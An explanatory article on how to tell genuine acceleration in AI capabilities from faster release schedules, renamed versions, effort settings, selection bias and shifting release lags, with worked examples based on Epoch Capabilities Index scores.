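# How to Tell Real Acceleration in AI Capabilities from Faster Releases and Marketing

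## What a release history can and cannot show

A release history is a dated list of AI models and their test scores, for one developer or the whole industry. Researchers, investors and governments read such lists to judge how fast AI is improving. Sometimes a list fills up more quickly because progress has sped up. But a developer can also change the list without its models improving any faster, by releasing models more often, giving small updates new names, publishing only its flattering scores or training its models for the tests.

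Google's releases in autumn 2026 are a small example. On 18 November, Google DeepMind, its AI division, released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The word "accelerate" in the title of *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a review by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, refers to the number of launches. Neon scored 61 on the firm's own index, one point above Gemini 4 Carbon, the model it was compared with, and it needed a higher effort setting to gain that point. With both models set to "high", Neon only matched Carbon in the firm's tests, but at less than half of Carbon's standard cost.

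A release history also leaves out whatever a developer has built but not released. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from the premise that the public cannot see this work. It proposes three figures that would reveal part of it: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how a company divides its computing power. Outsiders cannot work out any of these from release dates and scores.

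### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

A model is a neural network that a developer has trained on data and that people use for tasks such as writing text or code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so that different models get comparable scores. Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart. This is one reason to combine many benchmarks into one scale, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number.

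A release is a dated event that makes a model available to users. It may add no new capability, since a cheaper or faster version of an old model is also a release. The frontier is the best measured score among all models available by a given date. Analysts trace it by computing a running maximum, going through the models in order of release date and keeping only those that score higher than every earlier one.

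Epoch AI's scores for early 2025 are an example. OpenAI's o1 had set the frontier at 142.7 in December 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 in February, so it drops out of the series. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6 in March) and OpenAI's o3 (147.1 in April) stay in. Claude Opus 4 scored 143.0 in May and drops out, although it was the most capable Claude model on the index at the time.

Most releases drop out in this way. Of the 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 that Epoch AI analyzed, 17 were on the frontier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI then scored twenty more models with release dates up to 13 August, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic itself and several Chinese companies, and none scored higher. The measured frontier did not move that summer, even though a count of launches would have shown a very busy industry.

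A running maximum never falls, and it stays flat between records. A flat stretch could therefore mean that progress has stopped or that developers have better models they have not yet released.

### Four meanings of acceleration

People use "acceleration" for at least four patterns in a release history: more releases per year, larger gains per release, a level jump and a slope change. A level jump is a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate, and acceleration in the strict sense is an upward slope change.

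The table gives invented scores for four developers. Each improves by 10 points a year for the first twelve months, and then something changes. A dash means the developer released nothing that month.

| Month | More releases | Larger gains per release | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | – | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 12 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 18 | 115 | – | 123 | 120 |
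| 24 | 120 | 120 | 128 | 130 |
| 30 | 125 | – | 133 | 140 |
| 36 | 130 | 130 | 138 | 150 |

The developer in the "more releases" column goes from one model a year to two, but each new model adds 5 points instead of 10, so the yearly gain stays at 10 points. The developer with larger gains per release has done the reverse, waiting a year between models instead of six months. Its customers see each model improve on the last by twice as much as before, but its yearly gain is also still 10 points.

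In the "level jump" column, the month 18 model scores 13 points higher than its predecessor. The usual rate of 10 points a year accounts for five of those points, and the other eight are extra. The developer then returns to 10 points a year. The rate itself changes only in the last column, from 10 points a year to 20. The breakpoint is the date of that change, month 12, and the slope ratio is the rate after the breakpoint divided by the rate before it, which here is 2.

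A level jump and a slope change are hard to tell apart while they are recent. Between months 12 and 24, the developer with the level jump gains 18 points and the one with the slope change gains 20. At month 18, the level jump looks like the stronger acceleration. The columns separate clearly only in the following year, when the first developer gains 10 points and the second gains 20. A single strong model at the end of the series therefore gives an analyst very little evidence of which change occurred.

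Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four possible explanations for an unexpectedly strong Anthropic model. Two would leave the slope as it was. The result may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have increased its training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, by an unusually large factor in one round. Such an increase causes a level jump by bringing forward capability that would otherwise have arrived later, but a developer cannot keep increasing compute at that rate. The other two explanations would imply a lasting speed-up. Models may have learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or AI may have made Anthropic's own researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two explanations more plausible but does not rule out the others.

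The patterns can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of text before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast as that of other models. More frequent releases can make progress look faster through arithmetic alone, so as one safeguard Epoch AI repeated its fits on scores interpolated for every day between frontier releases.

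### Why the slope matters most

Forecasts extend the slope into the future, so a change in slope affects them much more than a one-time jump in level. Epoch AI puts frontier progress at 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain of 42 points takes three years at the faster rate and seven at the slower one. A one-time jump of 8 points, with progress at 14 points a year, brings every later milestone forward by only about seven months.

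Published forecasts depend heavily on this choice. Todd expects something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, in three to four years if existing trends continue and in one to two years if they accelerate. *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar calculation from the time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and the forecast takes this rate to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, so its timeline is based on a rate that it does not predict will last.

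Safety rules also depend on the answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines one of its thresholds partly by a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to limit capability itself. Each lab would adopt limits based on measurements of its models, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Faster capability gains would leave a lab less time before it reached the next limit.

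### A simple model of a published score

To find out whether a slope is real, it helps to split each published score into parts:

published score = capability when the developer finished the model + tuning towards the test + measurement error

The score then goes into the record under the date of release, which is later than the date on which the developer finished the model. The difference is the release lag:

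release date = date of completion + release lag

Something different can distort each part:

- Capability: a benchmark may cover only some of what models can do, or may be so close to saturation that further gains hardly register.
- Tuning: a developer may train a model on tasks that resemble the test, or publish only the tests on which it did well.
- Measurement error: a small number of questions, a small number of benchmarks or a lucky choice of settings may push a score up or down.
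- Release lag: a developer may hold a finished model back for months, or release it within days.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper on which the ECI builds, explicitly assumes that a single number can capture what a model is capable of. This simplification is convenient, but it can hide uneven progress. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models very effectively. A speed-up in these areas may be real and still not extend to work that is harder to check.

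Measurement error is easier to quantify. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3 at 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and o3-pro, released two months later, at 147.5 (146.0 to 151.3). O3-pro sets a new record in the running maximum, although its gain of less than half a point is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

### Why a distortion has to grow

The trend can be right even when the published scores are badly wrong. The rate of progress between two releases is the difference between their scores divided by the time between their release dates. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this rate, and neither does delaying both releases equally.

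Suppose a developer's models have true scores of 100, 110, 120 and 130 at the end of four successive years, and tuning always adds 4 points. The published scores are 104, 114, 124 and 134, which are all too high but still rise by 10 points a year. A constant release lag of six months doesn't change the slope either. It shifts the whole line six months later, so outsiders underestimate the developer's current models by about 5 points but still estimate the rate of progress correctly.

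Suppose the developer does no tuning for the first two models, then uses tuning to add 4 points to the third model's score and 8 to the fourth's. The published scores become 100, 110, 124 and 138. The slope rises from 10 points a year to 14, a slope ratio of 1.4, while capability improves at the same rate as before. The slope stays at 14 only if the tuning keeps growing. If the tuning stays at 4 points, the last score is 134, the slope returns to 10, and the tuning has produced only a one-time jump in level.

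Progress can appear to accelerate when the lag between finishing a model and releasing it shrinks. If a developer finishes two models a year apart, but releases the first after six months and the second immediately, the public sees them six months apart. A gain of 10 points over a year then looks like a rate of 20 points a year. This effect cannot continue for long, because the lag cannot fall below zero.

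A constant distortion shifts the level of a trend but not its slope, so only a distortion that keeps growing can imitate acceleration. To create a false breakpoint, it has to start growing, or start growing faster, at about the date of that breakpoint. If the boost from tuning had grown by 4 points every year since the beginning, the slope would be too steep throughout, but no breakpoint would appear. A real acceleration would even look weaker. A change from 10 points a year to 20 would appear as a change from 14 to 24, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.

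Distortions that grow over time can also hide an acceleration. As a benchmark approaches saturation, it holds down the scores of later models more than those of earlier ones. Random measurement error isn't biased in either direction, but with only a dozen or so frontier models, it can make a fitted line too steep or too shallow by chance.

The rule also allows a rough check on any claim that an acceleration is an illusion. On the ECI, reasoning models have improved 8 points a year faster than non-reasoning models. Tuning alone could explain that difference only if it had added about 14 extra points between September 2024 and June 2026. That is roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released fifteen months apart. Several smaller distortions could add up to the same amount, but each would have had to keep growing over that period.

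## Version numbers and renamed models

Developers choose their own version numbers, and no standard sets how much better a model must be to get a higher one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.9 points more than o3, which came out four months earlier. GPT-5.1 then scored 0.4 points less than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points more than GPT-5.1, a larger gain than GPT-5 had made over o3, even though GPT-5 was numbered as a new generation.

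### Names and scores that disagree

Mismatches of this kind are common in the dated scores that Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026.

| Earlier model | ECI | Later model | ECI | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.9 | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024) | 122.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) | 130.4 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | none |
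| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | different series |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 149.6 | up |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 157.7 | Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 155.9 | up |

Google released two models named Gemini 1.5 Flash four months apart, and the later one scored 7.9 points higher. OpenAI gained less, 6.5 points, in the seven months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. An analyst who keeps one row per name would miss Google's gain or give it the wrong date.

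Some of the differences may be noise. The 90% intervals of the two GPT-4 scores overlap, so the June version was not necessarily weaker, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same. GPT-4.5 scored below o1 because only o1 is a reasoning model. Claude Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper tier than Claude Opus 4.8, so the proper comparison is with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it beat by 3.7 points.

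### How developers choose names

OpenAI chose the name o1 to show that it was "resetting the counter back to 1" for a new class of model. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes Bob McGrew, then the company's chief research officer, as conceding that OpenAI was "terrible at naming". OpenAI followed o1 with o3, reportedly skipping o2 because of a trademark conflict with the British network company O2 (MSPoweruser, *OpenAI skips naming its reasoning model 'o2' to 'o3'*).

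OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.1* (2025) that it chose the number to reflect "meaningful improvements" within the GPT-5 generation. Much of the announcement is about a warmer tone and clearer answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* reports that the price stayed the same, the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 72.8% to 76.3%, and most other results barely moved.

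Seven months later OpenAI changed the system. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses the number for the generation and the names Sol, Terra and Luna for tiers of capability that can "advance on their own cadence". GPT-5.6 is therefore a generation of its own, whereas under the 2025 convention it would have been another upgrade within the GPT-5 generation.

Something similar happened with the Firefox browser in 2011, when its version numbers began rising faster because Mozilla changed its release schedule. Mozilla had taken more than six years to go from version 1.0 to version 4. It then began releasing a new version about every six weeks, with whatever features were ready, and reached version 9 by the end of the year.

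### The GPT-5 line, step by step

The main GPT-5 models are an example of what an analyst can learn by ignoring model names and comparing scores. The last column gives each gain as a yearly rate.

| Model | Release date | ECI (90% interval) | Days | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 (fixed) | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.31 (151.7 to 155.1) | 126 | 3.31 | 10 |
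| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.49 (154.6 to 158.4) | 84 | 3.18 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.67 (156.4 to 161.5) | 49 | 2.18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.06 (158.7 to 164.4) | 77 | 2.39 | 11 |

By April 2026, the rate had climbed from 10 to 14 to 16 points a year because OpenAI was releasing models at shorter intervals. This looked like acceleration, but the gain from each release had shrunk that spring from more than three points to about two. The July model brought the rate back to 11.

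The published intervals extend roughly two to three points either way, which is as large as the gains. Over a 49-day gap, a one-point error changes the yearly rate by more than seven points. If GPT-5.5's true score were 157.67, one point lower and well inside its interval, the last two yearly rates would be 9 and 16 instead of 16 and 11, and the apparent slowdown in July would become a speed-up.

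If the errors in the two scores are independent, a rough calculation shows that the rate between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could be from about −7 to 40 points a year. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so the errors are probably somewhat correlated and the real range is likely narrower. It would still be too wide to distinguish 16 points a year from 11.

Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol gives a much firmer answer. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and its *Methodology* explains that every other model's interval describes its position relative to the fixed models. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore gained 11.1 points on GPT-5, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4. Over 336 days, that is 12 points a year, with a range of about 9 to 16. A straight line between the two models' scores passes within one point of each model in between, and inside each of their intervals. OpenAI's models clearly improved, and a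 steady rate is enough to explain these five scores, though the scores don't prove that the rate was steady.

The result also depends on which models the analyst includes in the line. GPT-5.1 is missing from the table because it did not beat GPT-5. Including it would split the 126 days before GPT-5.2 into 98 days at about −1 point a year and 28 days at 48 points a year. This apparent acceleration comes from one minor update and a short gap. GPT-5.3 appears in Epoch AI's data only as GPT-5.3 Codex, a version for programming. Adding it would split the next step into rates of 19 and 4 points a year.

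### Tiers and prices

Models with the same version number can differ more than models released a year apart. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released two weeks after GPT-5.5, scored 143.6, about 15 points lower than GPT-5.5. The frontier takes roughly a year to rise that much. The three GPT-5.6 models, all released on 9 July 2026, were closer together, at 161.1 (Sol), 158.9 (Terra) and 156.2 (Luna).

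Prices show what kind of product each model is. Developers pay OpenAI per token, the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.5* lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 and $5 for GPT-5.5. Sol costs the same as GPT-5.5, and Terra costs the same as GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's flagship doubled in price between March and April 2026, while its score rose by about two points. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the flagship gained 4.6 points in 126 days, a rate of 13 points a year. A customer who kept paying $2.50 would have moved from GPT-5.4 to Terra and gained 2.4 points, a rate of 7 a year. About half of the flagship's gain therefore came with a higher price, though both gains are uncertain.

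The price per token is only a rough guide to cost, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) measured the cost per task directly and found that Terra cost about half as much as Sol, and Luna about 80% less than Sol. Progress can also mean lower prices. Terra roughly matches GPT-5.5 on the ECI at half the token price, which a list of record scores would not show.

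### "Pro" versions and effort settings

A "Pro" version may not be a new model. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5, with a setting that applies extra computation in parallel while it answers. It scored 161.7, three points above GPT-5.5 on the same day, which is a larger gain than OpenAI made from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists an input price of $30 per million tokens, six times that of the standard version.

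Mixing Pro and standard versions distorts a trend badly. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the rate appears to be 39 points a year, and the next step, to GPT-5.6 Sol, looks like a small decline. Using only record scores doesn't solve the problem, because five of the thirteen reasoning models on Epoch AI's frontier are Pro versions. Pro's advantage over standard also grew with each generation, from 0.3 points for GPT-5 to 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. A growing advantage can make a trend steeper, although the intervals are wide enough that the growth could be chance.

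Effort settings have a similar effect. They control how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers, and users can change them without changing the model. An earlier edition of the index, in which Epoch AI scored several settings separately, included three Claude Sonnet models both without extended thinking and with a thinking budget of 32,000 tokens. (These scores come from an older calculation and are not comparable with those above.)

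| Model | Release date | No extended thinking | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 136.2 | 139.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 136.3 | 140.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 138.1 | 142.5 |

Sonnet 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by about two points when both used the same setting. Someone who compared Sonnet 4 without thinking to Sonnet 4.5 with thinking would report a gain of six points. But more effort does not always raise the score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high.

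Comparing every model at its highest setting isn't fair either, because developers keep adding higher ones. GPT-5.5 has five effort levels, up to "xhigh". With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "max", which allows more time to reason, and "ultra", which by default runs four agents in parallel. The text of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, but the results table lists that score under Sol Ultra and gives Sol 90.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%.

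Time limits also affect scores. In the same results table, Sol scores 33.7% and GPT-5.5 scores 15.1% on ExploitGym, where agents try to turn real software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but Sol had six hours. Under a two-hour limit, OpenAI reports 24.9% for Sol and the same 15.1% for GPT-5.5, so nearly half of the difference in the table comes from the extra time.

The largest gap in scores comes from the harness, the software that passes a test's tasks to the model and manages its memory. Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's default one. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so the model can reuse earlier work. Epoch AI notes that many testers do not report details such as the prompt or the temperature (a setting for randomness), which makes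 it hard to find out why two scores for one model differ.

### Building a clean model list

Each entry in a model list needs four details besides its score:

- **A fixed identifier.** OpenAI offers dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, so that developers can keep using exactly the same version. A name like `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` does not identify one version permanently. The label in ChatGPT is looser still, since GPT-5.1 Auto sends each question to whichever model suits it best.
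- **The release date of that version.** For the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet this is October 2024, not June.
- **The setting.** This covers the effort level, the number of parallel agents, the time limit and the harness. Where the tester did not report one of these, the entry should say "unknown".
- **The price tier.** This means the tier name and the price per million tokens on the day of release.

All the scores should come from the same edition of an index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier table from Epoch AI and 153.06 in the September 2026 one. Epoch AI explains that new results can shift a model's score even when that model's own data have not changed.

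The analyst then compares each new entry with the most recent earlier entry in the same tier and setting. GPT-5.5 Pro is compared with GPT-5.4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, the comparison OpenAI makes in its safety report on GPT-5.5 Instant. When a developer introduces a new tier, the analyst needs to compare the new model with both the previous flagship and the best earlier model at the same price. GPT-6 Astra is one such case, because OpenAI launched it at $10 per million input tokens, twice the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

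## How the timing of releases changes the measured trend

Even with a clean model list, outsiders can see a developer's capability only when it releases a model. Releases come at irregular intervals, and each one shows a level of capability the developer had reached some time earlier.

### The effect of a changing release lag

Let C(t) be the score of the best model that a developer has finished by date t, and L(t) the release lag at that date. The best public model then matches what the developer already had at the earlier date t − L(t):

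public score = C(t − L(t))

If capability starts at a and grows by b points a year, this becomes:

public score = a + b(t − L(t))

The slope of the public trend is the rate at which that score changes:

public slope = b(1 − L′(t))

Here L′(t) is the rate of change of the lag, in years of lag per calendar year. It is zero when the lag is constant and negative when the lag is shrinking. A shrinking lag makes the public slope too steep.

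Suppose capability grows by 14 points a year, and during the second year the developer cuts its release lag from nine months to three. The lag falls by half a year in one year, so L′(t) is −0.5 and the public slope that year is 14 × 1.5, or 21 points a year.

| Month | Best internal model | Lag in months | Best public model | Public gain over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9 | 89.5 | – |
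| 12 | 114 | 9 | 103.5 | 14 |
| 24 | 128 | 3 | 124.5 | 21 |
| 36 | 142 | 3 | 138.5 | 14 |

With the old lag, the best public model at month 24 would have scored 117.5. The shorter lag permanently raises the public trend by 7 points, but the slope then returns to 14. An analyst at month 24 would measure a slope ratio of 1.5 and could not yet tell that the increase was a one-time jump in level.

A growing lag has the opposite effect and lowers the public slope. If the developer's lag grew back from three months to nine over a year, the public slope would drop to 7. While a developer releases nothing, its lag grows by one day every day, so L′(t) is 1 and the public slope is zero, however fast its researchers are progressing.

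To double the public slope in this way, a developer would have to cut its lag by 12 months every year, so the formula is a useful check on large accelerations. Suppose the true rate had stayed at the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, and a shrinking lag alone had produced the 14 points a year of reasoning models. The lag would have had to fall by 16 months a year, or about 28 months between September 2024 and June 2026. Developers would have needed models more than two years ahead of their public ones in September 2024.

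The industry's release lag can also change when a new developer takes the lead. If the leader holds models back for six months and an equally capable rival releases its own after one month, the public frontier jumps by five months of progress. At 14 points a year, that is about 6 points, even though neither company is improving its models any faster.

### Lucky scores at the frontier

Measurement errors cancel out in an average but not in a running maximum, because a model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record than one with an unlucky score.

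Take two equally able models and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly what the published interval for GPT-5.5 implies. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the two scores differ by 1.69 points on average. The higher one exceeds the truth by half of that, about 0.8 points. The excess grows with the number of models:

| Equally able models tested | Average excess of the best score |
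|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 3.8 |

Testing more models therefore raises the measured frontier by itself. If the number of models at the frontier grew from two to ten in a year, the measured frontier would gain an extra 1.5 points, and a true rate of 14 points a year would look like 15.5. Gaining another 1.5 points the following year would require growth from ten models to about a hundred, so the bias can raise the measured rate slightly for a while but cannot double it.

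*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) studies the same bias in machine learning competitions. A program that guesses 20 coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 such programs there is an 18% chance that at least one will. In a more realistic simulation, 1,000 programs with a true accuracy of 90% each answered 3,000 questions, and the best one scored 91.7% on average. A new program good enough to count as significantly better than the rest had only about a 10% chance of matching that score. A lucky record can therefore also hide real progress, when better models released later fail to beat it and so drop out of the series.

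The bias shrank when the simulated programs differed in ability or tended to get the same questions right. Under both conditions, the best score averaged 91.0%. Leading AI models probably meet both conditions to some extent, so the figures in the table above are closer to an upper limit.

In August 2026, four models scored within 1.5 points of one another on the ECI: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If they were equally capable, the highest score would overstate their ability by about 1.5 points on average. In December 2024, no other model scored that close to o1. The frontier rose by 19.8 points between o1 and Fable 5, so even the full 1.5 points would explain less than a tenth of the rise.

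Epoch AI also takes a maximum within the index. When a model has results at several effort settings or from several providers, the index uses the highest one on each benchmark. A developer that adds effort settings therefore gives its model more chances of a lucky result, on top of any real benefit from the extra computation. Epoch AI has since changed how it estimates uncertainty. Its *Our latest work* lists a 4 November 2026 report on a new Bayesian version of the ECI, which allows direct comparisons between models. These comparisons can help an analyst judge whether a new record is more than luck.

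### Four ways to prepare the data

In its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI prepared the same scores in four ways and fitted its trends to each.

| Preparation | Rows in the data | Fault it cures | Faults it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting releases | One for each model that beat all earlier ones | Weak and minor models no longer drag the trend down | Lucky scores; extra weight for busy periods |
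| Named releases | One for each main numbered model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A model no longer needs a high score to get in | Developers' naming choices; extra weight for busy periods |
| Daily maximum | One for each day, with the record as it stood | Busy periods no longer get extra weight | Lucky scores; an apparent speed-up when gaps shorten |
| Daily interpolated | One for each day, on a straight line between records | Shorter gaps no longer look like faster progress | Lucky scores; no values after the latest record |

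Periods with many releases get extra weight when each release counts as one row. o1's record from December 2024 stood for 104 days but supplies only one row. The 71 days from 31 March to 10 June 2025 supply three, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro, so a fitted line will shift towards the scores from that period. If the data instead has one row per day, showing the highest score to date, o1 gets 104 rows.

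But the daily maximum creates a new problem, because it stays flat between releases and jumps at each new record. If a developer's record scores rise 14 points a year and it releases a model every six months, each jump is 7 points, and the daily maximum is on average 3.5 points below the trend line through the record scores. With a release every two months, each jump is 2.3 points and the average gap is 1.2. Moving from the first schedule to the second over a year adds 2.3 points to the daily maximum, so a steady gain of 14 points a year looks like about 16.

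Interpolating between records removes the steps in the daily maximum. In early February 2025, halfway between the releases of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the daily maximum is still o1's 142.7, while the interpolated value is about a point higher. But an analyst needs the next record to draw the line. The interpolated series cannot cover the summer of 2026 until a model beats Fable 5, so it cannot show a slowdown that is still going on.

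Of the four preparations, only the one using named releases does not select models by their scores, so it is a good check on the bias of the running maximum. However, it depends on which models developers choose to call main models, and it covers only three companies.

For the record-setting and named releases, Epoch AI averaged prediction errors both over releases and over days, so that periods with many releases would not dominate the comparison. Its broad conclusions held in all four preparations, but none of them corrects for a changing release lag, because they all start from public release dates.

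### How often developers release models

Release counts have risen quickly. The table below shows the number of models in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, with the number of distinct launch dates in brackets.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 (3) | 10 (8) | 17 (10) |
| Anthropic | 3 (3) | 6 (4) | 7 (6) |
| Google | 4 (2) | 9 (6) | 13 (12) |
| All three | 11 (8) | 25 (18) | 37 (28) |
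| New frontier records | 1 | 6 | 7 |

In the tally, OpenAI released seven more models in 2025 than in 2024, but on only two more dates. Much of the increase came from "mini" and "nano" versions released alongside a larger model. Across the three companies, releases rose by almost half in 2025, while the number of records rose from six to seven. The frontier gained 12.4 points that year, less than the 16.5 it gained in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The tally covers only models with enough test results for the index, so the true number of releases is higher.

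Other counts differ widely because they use different definitions of a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only major models and finds 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI and 8 from Google between the start of 2023 and June 2026. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, an aggregator that also lists minor variants, shows 32 releases from OpenAI in 180 days of late 2026, against 18 from Google and 16 from Anthropic. The same page shows 30% fewer releases across all developers in the latest 30 days than in the 30 before, but this drop does not show that AI progress slowed by a similar amount.

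SwiftAlerts tested the management scholar Ethan Mollick's expectation that labs whose AI helps to improve itself would release models faster. It found that Anthropic's yearly rate of releases had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern. Its count gives Meta a rate of zero in mid-2026, although Epoch AI's data include Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026. At least one lab's measured trend therefore depends on which models the author counted as frontier models.

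A stricter measure is how long a developer takes to beat its own best score on a benchmark. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured these gaps on 20 benchmarks and found a median of 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. OpenAI's mean gap was 4.4 months because its records on some benchmarks stood for a long time. The gaps don't measure how much scores improved, and a lucky score can shorten them.

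Google released models often in 2026, but its best score rose slowly. It released four models in its cheaper Flash series within 106 days, but not the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro it had promised for June, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Two of the Flash models came out only three weeks apart, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). On the ECI, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash both scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February. Gemini 3.7 Flash then beat 3.1 Pro by 2.5 points in August. Google's best public score therefore rose by about 5 points a year between February and August, well below the industry's rate of 14.

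The four Gemini 4 models that Google DeepMind released within seven weeks that autumn had different purposes. In Google's own comparison, which Willison reproduces, the fast, cheap Hydrogen scores six points below Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. Neon scored one point higher than Carbon, and its standard token price was 25% lower. Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

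### Delayed, limited and withdrawn releases

Developers also move release dates for reasons unrelated to capability. A late flagship is the hardest case to interpret because outsiders can't tell from the release record why it is late. If Google had finished Gemini 3.5 Pro by June and held it back, its release lag was growing and its public scores understated its capability. If the model was not yet good enough, Google's capability was behind schedule.

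Limited previews give a model more than one plausible release date. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that records of open-weight models, which anyone can download, track four milestones: the announcement, access through the developer's servers, publication of the weights and use by a given group. The Chinese company Moonshot opened server access to Kimi K3 when it announced the model on 16 July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. At a trend of 14 points a year, an eleven-day difference in the release date corresponds to 0.4 points of progress, and a three-month difference to 3.5 points.

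The main risk is changing the rule for dating models partway through a series. Suppose two models are released a year apart and score 14 points apart, and each has a three-month preview before its general release. An analyst who dates the older model by its general release and the newer one by its preview will measure a nine-month gap and a rate of almost 19 points a year instead of 14. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) avoids this by applying one rule to 785 model versions. It dates each version by Artificial Analysis' release date or by its first week of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, whichever is earlier.

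**Models kept internal** have no release date. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while 20% expected a public release. One interviewee thought a company might use its strongest model only to train cheaper models, which it would sell. Public scores would then understate the company's true capability. If that gap grew, it would hide an acceleration, and releasing the strongest model would then look like a sudden leap.

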